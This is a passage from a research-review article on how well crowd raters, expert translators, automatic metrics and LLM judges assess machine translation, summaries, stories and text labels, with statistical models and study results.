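In the same experiment, the raters who judged meaning rated machine translation more favourably than those who judged fluency. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was supposed to be the strong point of neural translation. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that machine translation follows the source wording more closely, and most of the raters who saw the source were native speakers of Chinese. A literal English sentence may sound more natural to someone with the Chinese in mind.

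A reference translation can also lead raters who read no Chinese to mark down valid translations that differ from it. In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) selected texts on which WMT's Chinese–English raters and professionals disagreed strongly, and had a bilingual speaker judge them again as good or bad. The speaker's judgments agreed more often with those of the professionals. In one case, the crowd had marked down a valid translation whose structure differed from that of the reference. One version said "posted a video to celebrate" and the other "congratulated via video".

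Both findings are consistent with WMT's raters ranking the paraphrased German translation low, though the SQM crowd did not. The evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence that non-expert raters miss errors.

### Fluent and confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and used hidden instructions to make some texts cautious and others authoritative. Crowd workers from the platform Prolific marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers marked a smaller sample themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals to answer.

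| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. Random carelessness would lower the crowd's count for every tone without reversing the order of the tones. Inattention is also unlikely, because in a companion experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong request, and workers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time.

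The researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Their percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious texts, 12 in 59 unmodified ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. These counts are small, so their ordering of the three tones could be partly due to chance. The method of combining labels probably also widens the gap. In the companion experiment, the researchers took the most common label for each text, so an error that only one worker in four noticed would not be counted.

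In the companion experiment, workers also rated answers to the wrong request as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the request. A bad overall impression apparently worsens ratings of qualities that should be judged separately. If good impressions have a similar effect, workers would rate a text as more accurate because its prose is fluent.

### Where the noise comes from

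Inattention is the most obvious source of noise, and platform approval ratings do not rule it out. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Of the 200 who took part, 62 still failed an attention check. The professional translators in the 2018 document experiment missed only 6 of 168 planted nonsense translations, each time by judging the two translations equal.

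Raters also differ in how they use scales. When those professionals compared whole documents for meaning, one declared no ties in 50 comparisons and another declared 15. These differences matter little if everyone rates every system, but WMT's raters in 2020 did not.

Too few ratings leave this noise in the result. In the model, with no shared bias, a panel needs five experts with a noise variance of 1 to reach a correlation of 0.9 with quality, or 18 non-experts with a noise variance of 4. A crowd can therefore be cheaper for the same correlation if each rating costs less than about a quarter of an expert's, but only if shared bias is small.

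### Workers who use language models

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some crowd workers have used language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries to a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. With only 46 summaries, the confidence intervals for these estimates together run from 20% to 61%.

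*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated the share of summaries written with such models at about a third. In a second experiment, the share was 27.6% with no restrictions. Asking workers directly not to use the models and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying reduced it to 15.9%. The summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written kept more of the important keywords but were more alike, scoring 45.6% on a similarity measure, compared with 27.1% for the others.

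More recent figures depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute opinion survey in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model, because these participants either admitted it or showed telltale patterns of copying and pasting. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been independent people. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the estimate to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were then of very low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. The drop on Prolific since 2023 doesn't show a trend, because giving an opinion is much easier than summarising a medical abstract.

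*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds had seen signs of language model use in their data. Ten of those 44 had taken no precautions, five of them because they were unsure what to do.

These measurements all come from tasks in which workers write text. None of them covers workers who let a model choose a score, which would be harder to detect because a number has no writing style. Workers who copied scores from the same model would repeat its mistakes, turning independent noise into shared bias. Suppose 20 raters have a noise variance of 4 and no shared bias, so their average score has a correlation of 0.91 with quality. If ten of them copy scores from one model with an error variance of 1, the correlation drops to 0.86, and adding more raters cannot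 raise it above 0.89 if half of them still copy. A worker rating alone would do better by copying, with the correlation rising from 0.45 to 0.71. Copying therefore does the most harm in large panels, where researchers rely on independent errors.

Copying would also spoil any comparison between a crowd and an LLM judge, because the copying itself would make them agree. Openly showing workers a model's suggestions can have the same effect. In an experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) found that showing crowd workers a language model's suggested labels changed which labels they chose. Language models then scored significantly higher against those labels. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster.

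Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect workers who copy a language model, using only labels. The researcher has a language model label the items. A worker's score rises when their label matches another worker's on the same item, and falls if the two workers' labels also match across two different items that the model labelled the same. Someone who only copies the model scores near zero, because their agreement with others carries no information beyond the model's labels. The method is much weaker against a worker who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the model's answer.

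None of this explains the results of the 2020 and 2021 translation studies, which came before ChatGPT.

### The case for crowds

Graham and colleagues offer the best-developed defence of crowd rating. They argue that agreement with experts is a poor way to select workers because experts often disagree with each other. They let each worker develop their own way of scoring and use the damaged translations described earlier to check only that each worker is consistent.

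Standardising and averaging the scores removes much of the noise, and standardising did improve WMT's 2020 rankings. But as the number of ratings grows, the average approaches the true quality plus any bias the raters share. A worker who never sees the source can consistently overlook the same mistranslations and still pass every check. The rankings this method reproduced came from WMT's researchers, whom Läubli and colleagues count as non-experts, so the workers and researchers may have missed some of the same errors.

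| Remedy | Effect on noise | Effect on shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out careless workers | Large | Little or none |
| Standardising each rater's scores | Removes differences in strictness | None |
| More ratings per text | Divides it by the number of raters | None |
| Showing the source and the whole document | Uncertain | Removes bias due to missing information |
| Marking specific errors under clear guidelines | Usually lowers it | Lowers it if raters can recognise the errors |
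| Training | Usually lowers it | Lowers it if it teaches what experts look for |

Screening can even produce the high agreement that is associated with shared bias in the model. Zhang and colleagues gave 200 workers instructions with examples, tested them on summaries the researchers had already rated, and kept the 12 who passed and then completed another hour of rating. The two workers who agreed most reached a kappa of 0.55, while three researchers who did the same task reached only 0.268. Yet the screening, which cost about $43 per worker, produced consistency more than correctness, since the 12 matched expert judgements on a later subset less well than the researchers had hoped.

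Changing the task seems a more promising way to reduce bias that raters share. In the 2018 document experiment, the share of judgements that favoured the human translation for its meaning rose from 41% to 52% when raters saw whole articles. Context does not guarantee good rankings, though, since the Chinese–English SQM crowd of 2020 also saw the source and the surrounding document and still ranked the systems poorly.

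A team that has expert scores for a sample of texts can estimate which problem it has. Rearranging the model's formula gives

$$\frac{1}{r^2} = 1 + b + \frac{n}{k}$$

Suppose single workers correlate with the experts at 0.41 and averages of five workers at 0.60. Then $1/r^2$ is about 6 for single workers and 2.8 for the averages. Averaging five workers reduces the noise term from $n$ to $n/5$, so the difference of 3.2 is four fifths of $n$, and $n$ is about 4. Subtracting $n/5$ from 2.8 leaves about 2, which equals $1 + b$, so the bias term $b$ is about 1. Hiring more workers therefore cannot raise the correlation above about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. This calculation assumes the expert scores have no noise. If they come from only one or two experts per text, it will overstate the crowd's bias.

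## Why a metric can come closer to experts than a crowd does

In the 2020 data, metric scores for single segments agreed only weakly with professional translators' scores. Metrics could still come closer than WMT's raters to the professionals' ranking of whole systems, mainly because very little of a metric's error is random. A metric also costs so little to run that it can score every segment of every system, and a learned metric can filter out much of the random error in the human scores it was trained on.

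### Scores without noise

A program such as BLEU or COMET gives the same text the same score every time. In the model from the previous section its noise variance is zero, so everything wrong with its scores counts as bias. If that bias has a variance of 0.5, the metric correlates with true quality at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5}} \approx 0.82$$

A crowd with a shared bias of 1 never catches up, because even an unlimited number of raters reaches only 0.71. A crowd with no shared bias and a noise variance of 4 overtakes the metric once researchers average more than eight raters per text. In general, the metric is ahead as long as

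$$b_{\text{metric}} < b_{\text{crowd}} + \frac{n}{k}$$

Few evaluations collect eight ratings per segment, and those at WMT in 2020 averaged less than one. With so few ratings, even a bad metric can correlate better with quality than the crowd does. A metric with a bias of 3 has a correlation of only 0.50, but a single unbiased rater with a noise variance of 4 has a correlation of 0.45. Noise in the expert scores lowers both correlations by the same factor, so it does not change which is higher.

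LLM judges fit this description less well, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may score the same translation differently on each run. *GEMBA V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) dealt with this by having GPT-4.1-mini judge each segment ten times, dropping outlying scores and taking a weighted average of the rest. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) turned off the random choice of words to make the scores reproducible.

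Neither approach removes bias, and asking similar models for more opinions may not help much either. *JABER* (2026) tested this with LLMBar, in which models choose the better of two answers. Two models that make mistakes independently will sometimes both be wrong by chance. On LLMBar's hardest questions, the rate of joint errors beyond chance was 5.3 percentage points higher for models from the same family than for models from different families. On another test, same-family models were 18 points more likely to repeat a first judge's mistake.

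### Scoring every segment

Averaging over thousands of segments removes most of the bias that varies between segments, so errors in ranking systems come mainly from any remaining tendency to favour one system over another.

Suppose that one system is truly 1 point better than another on a 100-point scale. Human raters have no bias, but the difference between the scores they give the two systems varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 20. If they rate 100 segments, the average difference has a standard deviation of 20/√100, or 2. The chance that they put the better system first is

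$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2}\right) \approx 69\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Now suppose that a metric's score differences have a standard deviation of 10 per segment and that it scores 2,000 segments. Random variation in its average is then only 10/√2000, or about 0.22. But the metric also favours some systems for reasons unrelated to quality, and across pairs of systems this bias has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that it puts the better system first is

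$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.22^2}}\right) \approx 84\%$$

The raters would need about 381 segments to do equally well. The table also covers other cases, including raters who share a bias as large as the metric's.

| Judge | 100 segments | 2,000 segments | Unlimited segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Raters with a bias of 1 point | 67% | 82% | 84% |
| Metric with a bias of 1 point | 76% | 84% | 84% |

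The biased raters need to score 8,000 segments to match the metric's performance on 2,000. Unbiased raters who score all 2,000 segments easily beat the metric, so its advantage depends on human ratings being scarce or biased.

The 84% is an average over many pairs of systems. For any one pair, the metric's bias is fixed. If it favours the worse system by 2 points, the metric will rank that system higher on almost every test set of 2,000 segments, so repeating the test on new text is unlikely to correct the error.

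### What real contests show

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured this trade-off on four years of WMT contests for translation into English, from 2016 to 2019. The 261 systems formed 1,324 pairs, with between 1,312 and 5,612 human judgements per system. Wei and Jia resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how often a metric and the human ratings would disagree about the better system of a pair, and then split that error into parts:

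$$\text{error} = c_0 \cdot \text{noise} + \text{bias} + c_1 \cdot \text{variance}$$

Noise is the chance that a finite set of human ratings ranks the wrong system higher. Bias is 1 if the metric's usual prediction for a pair of systems is wrong and 0 if it is right. Variance is the chance that the metric's prediction differs from its usual one because of the particular segments in the test. The factor $c_1$ is 1 when the usual prediction is right and −1 when it is wrong, since a metric that is usually wrong about a pair will occasionally be right by chance. The factor $c_0$ ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero when the metric's prediction is nearly random.

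BERTScore is a metric that compares words by the numerical representations a language model gives them, so a synonym can count as a near match.

| | Total error | Noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| chrF | 12.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Human ratings | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0 (assumed) | 4.7% |

Nearly all the metrics' error is bias, so a larger test set would barely reduce it. Even with an unlimited test set, BERTScore would still get about 114 of the 1,324 pairs wrong. Human ratings at WMT's full scale were more accurate than any of these metrics, with an error of 4.7% once Wei and Jia removed the noise in the standard. But nearly all the humans' error comes from having a limited number of ratings, so it grows as that number shrinks. It equals BERTScore's error at about 600 judgements per system and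 exceeds it with fewer.

More careful raters would only partly close the gap. Wei and Jia simulated a perfect annotator, who gives every segment the average score it would get from unlimited human ratings. Some of a system's translations are better than others, so even this annotator needs to score many segments to estimate the system's overall quality. BERTScore estimated it about as accurately as 300 of the annotator's judgements did. The perfect annotator would need at least 10,000 judgements to reliably detect a 1-point difference between systems. This is far more than the 381 in the example above, partly because Wei and Jia required a statistically significant result about 90% of the time. The top five Chinese–English systems of 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

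BERTScore also found a statistically significant difference in over half of the pairs for which the human ratings did not. This is weaker evidence for BERTScore than it seems, because a significance test on a metric's scores checks whether another sample of text would give the same result, and a strongly biased metric would pass that test easily.

Even a metric with low variance will be inaccurate if its bias is large enough. On a set of 17 summarisation systems, the best metrics that Wei and Jia tested disagreed with expert ratings on 29.6% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias. The experts' own error was 6.7%.

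The main weakness of the translation analysis is its standard of correctness. Wei and Jia treat the average of infinitely many ratings by WMT's crowd workers and researchers as correct, and they acknowledge that professionals might disagree with it. If the raters all miss an error that a metric penalises, the analysis counts the metric as biased. If the raters and the metric both mark down wording because it differs from the reference, the analysis counts neither as biased. The figure of 600 judgements therefore measures how well BERTScore predicts the opinion of WMT's raters, and BERTScore's value as a predictor of expert opinion could be higher or lower.

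### Learning from noisy ratings

A learned metric can be more accurate than the people whose ratings it learned from. Suppose one worker carelessly gives a good translation 30 out of 100 and another gives a very similar translation 90. Nothing in the two texts tells the metric which worker was careless. Training usually minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual scores, and the best prediction is then the average score for texts of that kind:

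$$f(x) = E[\text{rating} \mid x] = \text{quality}(x) + \text{shared bias}(x)$$

A metric trained on crowd ratings can average out the noise of individual raters, much as researchers do when they average many raters. It still keeps the bias those raters share, so if they consistently overrated fluent mistranslations, the metric can learn to do the same. Suppose quality, shared bias and individual noise are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. A single rater then correlates with quality at 0.41, while a metric that learned perfectly from such raters would reach 0.71. Real metrics do less well because their training data are limited and they learn some of the noise.

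COMET begins with XLM-R, a language model already trained on text in about 100 languages. XLM-R serves as the encoder, which turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A smaller network compares the three lists and outputs a score, and training adjusts both networks until the scores come close to human ones. A later version, xCOMET-XXL, uses an encoder with 11 billion parameters, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026). Freitag and colleagues mention that COMET's developers had already tuned it on MQM labels in 2020.

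MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, a general language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Juraska and colleagues converted it into an encoder and added a final layer that turns the average of its internal representation of the text into a single number. They then trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned from the DA scores given between 2015 and 2023, mostly by non-expert raters. The researchers reduced the noise in these scores by standardising each rater's scores, combining the ratings of each segment and capping extreme values. They also left out the 2021 ratings of translations into English because of their low quality.

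In the second stage, half of the human-rated data was the same DA scores, now in raw form and converted to the MQM scale, and the other half was MQM scores from professional translators. A label in the input indicated which type of score to predict, so the model could learn the experts' standards separately from those of the other raters. In both stages the researchers added artificial examples, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, to teach the model about kinds of bad translations that were rare in the human data.

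The next two tables show how closely versions of the metric with different training agreed with human experts on data from 2024. The first gives the percentage of translation pairs for the same segment that the metric ordered as the experts did, with ties counted.

| Training data | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 50.4 | 68.5 | 54.5 |
| MQM only | 54.7 | 68.8 | 56.4 |
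| DA, then DA and MQM | 55.7 | 69.3 | 58.2 |

The second gives the corresponding accuracy for pairs of whole systems, using a measure that also takes into account how certain each ranking is.

| Training data | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 85.6 | 82.1 | 92.6 |
| MQM only | 85.6 | 78.6 | 89.9 |
| DA, then DA and MQM | 86.6 | 77.9 | 92.9 |

Training on expert scores clearly helped the metric score single segments in two of the three language pairs. The version trained only on DA scores ranked systems at least as well as the version trained only on MQM scores, and for English–Spanish it did better than both other versions. A metric trained on non-expert ratings can therefore rank systems about as well as one trained on expert ratings, at least when there are a great many non-expert ratings. Juraska and colleagues had the resources for only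 one training run per version, so small differences in these tables may be due to chance.

Training also makes metrics much better than word overlap at scoring single translations. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), MetricX scores had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores for translation between widely used languages, compared with 0.42 for a version of chrF and 0.37 for BLEU. Between languages with little available text, the correlation fell to 0.44 for MetricX and 0.39 for the chrF version.

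### Judges that list errors

An LLM judge can use the experts' method without any training on their scores. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a model to list the major and minor errors in a translation, and then asked it in a second query to count them. The score follows from the counts:

$$\text{score} = -w \cdot n_{\text{major}} - n_{\text{minor}}$$

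The weight $w$ is adjustable because some models label errors as major more readily than others. For the running example, "I don't speak Spanish!", a judge that worked as intended would list the same three errors as a professional. Under the weights in *GEMBA V2*, it would also give the same penalty of 10.1.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on 54 systems from the 2022 contest. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it ordered 91.2% of system pairs as the professionals did. Asking the same model directly for a score gave 86.5%, and the best learned metric reached 85.0%. On single English–German segments, the learned metric was more accurate, at 60.4% against 56.7%. The open models did much better when they listed and counted the errors in separate queries. Combining the two steps in a single reply lowered Mixtral's accuracy on systems from 84.0% to 60.2%.

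Kim and colleagues divided the work further in their entry to WMT's 2026 contest. GPT-4.1-mini checks accuracy against the source, fluency from the translation alone, and the consistency of names and terms across the whole document. It rates each error from 1 to 4, and the score is minus the sum of the ratings, so errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give −6. Human raters may prefer literal wording when they see the source, and hiding it during the fluency check might reduce any such preference in the model. The model may still prefer literal wording, though. On average, it ranked human-corrected machine translations first but placed translations that people had written from scratch in the middle. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to test whether this reflected a bias or a real difference in quality.

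The lists of errors match the experts' only roughly. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four language models with professional annotators on WMT data from 2023. It used the F1 score, which is 1 when two annotators mark the same errors and 0 when they have none in common.

| Errors compared | Two professionals | A model and a professional |
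|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

The models came much closer to the professionals on major errors than on minor ones. This may be why they can rank systems well despite their mediocre error lists, since ranking by major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full MQM score in 2020. As systems improve and make fewer major errors, the models' weakness with minor ones will matter more.

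### Training metrics on model-made labels

LLM judges are slow and expensive to run on large amounts of text. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) therefore uses one only to produce training data for a smaller metric. GPT-4o marked errors in 20,703 Chinese–English and 10,121 English–German segments. Wang and colleagues then trained one version of COMET on these labels and another on human MQM labels, both without reference translations.

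GPT-4o was too strict at first, marking 3.3 errors per segment while people marked 1.6. The researchers had it rate each error's severity from 1 to 5, discarded errors rated 1 or 2, and counted a 3 as minor and anything higher as major. In their Chinese–English tests, this reduced the count to about 1.4 errors per segment.

The table shows how the two versions' scores correlated with human MQM scores on other segments.

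| Test segments | GPT-4o labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Chinese–English, worst | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Chinese–English, best | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| English–German, all | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| English–German, worst | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| English–German, best | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as on par. That is fair for Pearson's correlation, but GPT-4o's labels did worse on rank correlation in both language pairs (0.38 against 0.41, and 0.19 against 0.33). They suggest that GPT-4o's labels helped with bad translations because a model is more consistent than human annotators. If so, the gain comes from lower noise. The negative correlations for the best translations look more like bias, because random label errors would pull these correlations toward zero, not below it. Each result comes from a single training run.

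### Why even word overlap beat the 2020 ratings

BLEU and chrF are not trained on human ratings, so the filtering of noisy labels cannot explain why they came closer to experts than WMT's ratings did in 2020. The remaining explanations are that their scores contain no noise and that they score every segment.

These two advantages may not fully explain the English–German result. WMT's raters gave about 670 ratings per system, and Wei and Jia found BERTScore equivalent to about 600. chrF and BLEU are more biased than BERTScore, so they are equivalent to fewer ratings. By those figures, the raters should have done slightly better than chrF. One possible reason they didn't is that they rated whole documents, which made each rating less informative. They may also have had a shared bias, which Wei and Jia's analysis assumes they don't have. And with only seven systems, chance could account for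 much of the difference.

The crowd that used SQM was less qualified than WMT's English–German raters, but it rated every segment of every system at least once, and its ranking came as close to the experts' as chrF's did. This suggests that much of the WMT raters' disagreement with experts came from having too few ratings, spread unevenly, although the rating scale was different too. The gap is smaller in Chinese–English, where the simple metrics led WMT's raters by less than one pair of systems.

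Word overlap could come closer to expert judgments than the crowd did only because the systems being compared were all strong machine translation systems, which its bias affected in similar ways. Its effects were no longer similar once human translations were added to the comparison.

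## Evidence from summaries, stories, chat answers and text labels

Outside translation, automatic judges have also agreed with experts more closely than non-experts did in tests on summaries, text labels and emotional support. Nearly all of these judges are large language models, and there is much less evidence for older metrics. Some of the best-known studies compare experts with only a crowd or only a model, so they can't show which of the two agrees with experts more closely.

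### Summaries

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) found that crowd workers gave high marks to summaries that read well but left out the main point. They used entries to the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, where competing programs wrote a 100-word summary of ten news articles on each of 44 topics. Eight expert judges had divided the summaries among themselves and scored each one from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu chose eight systems that covered the full range of expert scores and paid two Mechanical Turk workers to score each summary from those systems. The workers saw two reference summaries instead of the articles.

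System F copied the opening sentences of the newest article. The experts considered it the best written but ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first for both. Kendall's tau between the two overall rankings is 0.50, calculated from the orders Gillick and Liu published after adjusting for differences between judges and topics. Five of the seven pairs of systems that the workers ordered differently from the experts involve F, and leaving it out raises tau to 0.81.

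Hiring more workers would not have corrected a mistake that most of them shared. Their ratings were also very noisy, and two workers who scored the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points. Differences between raters explained 44% of the variation in the workers' overall scores, while differences between systems explained only 5%. For the experts, these figures were 28% and 13%. Gillick and Liu did not test a metric, so their study cannot show whether one would have done better.

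*SummEval* (2020) has a much larger set of ratings, covering 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that were more than two points apart and could see each other's scores.

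The workers' agreement with each other was below the acceptable range, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49. The experts' alpha was even lower at first, at 0.41, but rose to 0.71 after the second round. The workers' average score for a summary had almost no correlation with the experts' average. The workers gave similar scores for all four qualities, perhaps because their overall impression of a summary influenced every rating.

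The narrow range of some expert scores may have lowered the correlation. For factual consistency, the experts' average was above 4.8 out of 5 for 12 of the 17 system versions listed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their averages for coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18.

*SummEval* also compares metrics with the experts, but only on whole systems. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with references. Its single-word version had a tau of 0.25 with the experts for coherence and 0.53 for consistency. ChrF had a higher tau for coherence (0.40) and the same tau for consistency. Averaging each system's scores over 100 articles removed much of the noise, so these correlations are not comparable with the crowd's near-zero correlation on single summaries.

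In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) applied Krippendorff's alpha to the crowd and expert ratings in *SummEval* and to scores from three openly available language models. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was at most 0.247. The models' agreement with the experts was somewhat higher but still modest.

More recent work suggests that the crowd ratings in this dataset make good LLM judges look worse than they are. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical model that accounts for each rater's strictness to estimate the quality of each summary, once from human ratings and once from the ratings of seven language models with at least 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the three experts.

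The 0.69 may be somewhat inflated. The experts had reconciled many of their differences, and *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) lists *SummEval* among the datasets that may have leaked into models' training data. The language models and the experts also found different summaries hard to rate. Cong and colleagues measured how far ratings deviated from their statistical model's predictions, and the language models' deviations correlated with the experts' at only 0.09. The language models had the most trouble with factual consistency.

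*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) also compares all three groups, using 522 summaries of customer-support conversations. An expert auditor checked whether each summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. On almost every measure, a judge based on GPT-4o matched the auditor's answers more closely than the majority verdict of three rounds of human annotation did, and it was about 15 times faster. However, the standard was one person's opinion, and answering yes-or-no questions like these is closer to labelling than to rating quality.

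### Stories

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked whether raters could tell human stories from those of GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often wandered off the topic. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a human story and a GPT-2 story. Three English teachers and three Mechanical Turk workers rated every story from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

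*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) repeated the design with three other English teachers and with language models as judges. The table shows how many points higher, on average, each group rated the human stories.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers (2021) | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Workers, stories shown separately | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
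| Workers, stories shown together | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers (2023) | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 0.85 |

The ranges for workers come from running the task with human stories on three different days. On some days, the workers rated GPT-2's stories as highly as the human ones. Many workers had hardly read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

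Inattention was only part of the problem, because workers who saw both stories side by side rated them about two thirds as far apart as the teachers did. When the stories appeared separately, different workers rated the human and the GPT-2 stories, so neither group could compare the two. The same three teachers rated both sets, a week apart, so the experiment exaggerates how much teaching experience matters. The teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the workers.

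Chiang and Lee conclude that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, gives more convincing results than Mechanical Turk. They relied on the 2021 result for Mechanical Turk instead of hiring their own workers. But the workers who saw the human and machine stories together rated them further apart than text-davinci-003 did on every quality except grammar, although the model's ratings also covered less of the scale. Two weaker models did not clearly rate the human stories higher.

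A judge could also pass this test by rating human prose higher in general, without distinguishing good stories from bad ones. On the human stories alone, the tau between text-davinci-003's ratings and the teachers' average ratings was between 0.14 and 0.19 for grammar, coherence and likability, and 0.38 for relevance. The results for GPT-2's stories were similar. Neither study shows that a model judges individual stories better than a crowd does, and the evidence from professional creative writing is less favourable to LLM judges.

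### Labelling texts

Labelling a text means putting it in a defined category, such as tweets about a smoking ban. The rule for the category can usually be written down, and the rater needs only the rule and the text. Judging quality often requires comparing the text with a source, noticing what is missing, or applying standards that professionals learn through practice. A crowd or a model can therefore label texts well and still judge their quality badly.

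*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports the best-known labelling result. On 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than Mechanical Turk workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks included judging a text's relevance, topic and stance. ChatGPT also had higher "intercoder agreement" than both the workers and trained annotators, but for a single model this can only mean agreement between its own runs, which measures consistency rather than accuracy.

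Törnberg tested GPT-4 on political tweets in the same year. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), GPT-4, without seeing any examples first, labelled the tweets better than human annotators. Törnberg reported that it outperformed experts as well as crowd workers, which is possible only if the correct answers do not come from those experts. The same survey describes a less one-sided result, in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one labelling task and matched them on two others.

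Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and measured how often different groups gave the same answer, without treating any group's labels as correct. The groups were 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers themselves, who were PhD students trained in political science. All three groups followed the same written instructions.

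| Average Krippendorff's alpha | Seven studies where researchers agreed most | Other seven studies |
|---|---|---|
| Between the researchers | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between models and researchers | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. In both sets of studies, the crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

The same texts were also difficult for the models and the researchers. In the seven studies with higher agreement, when two of the researchers gave a text the same label, the models matched the third about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the figure fell to 66%. The crowd workers also disagreed more on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. When they clarified the instructions for one study, agreement between the researchers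 rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with the researchers.

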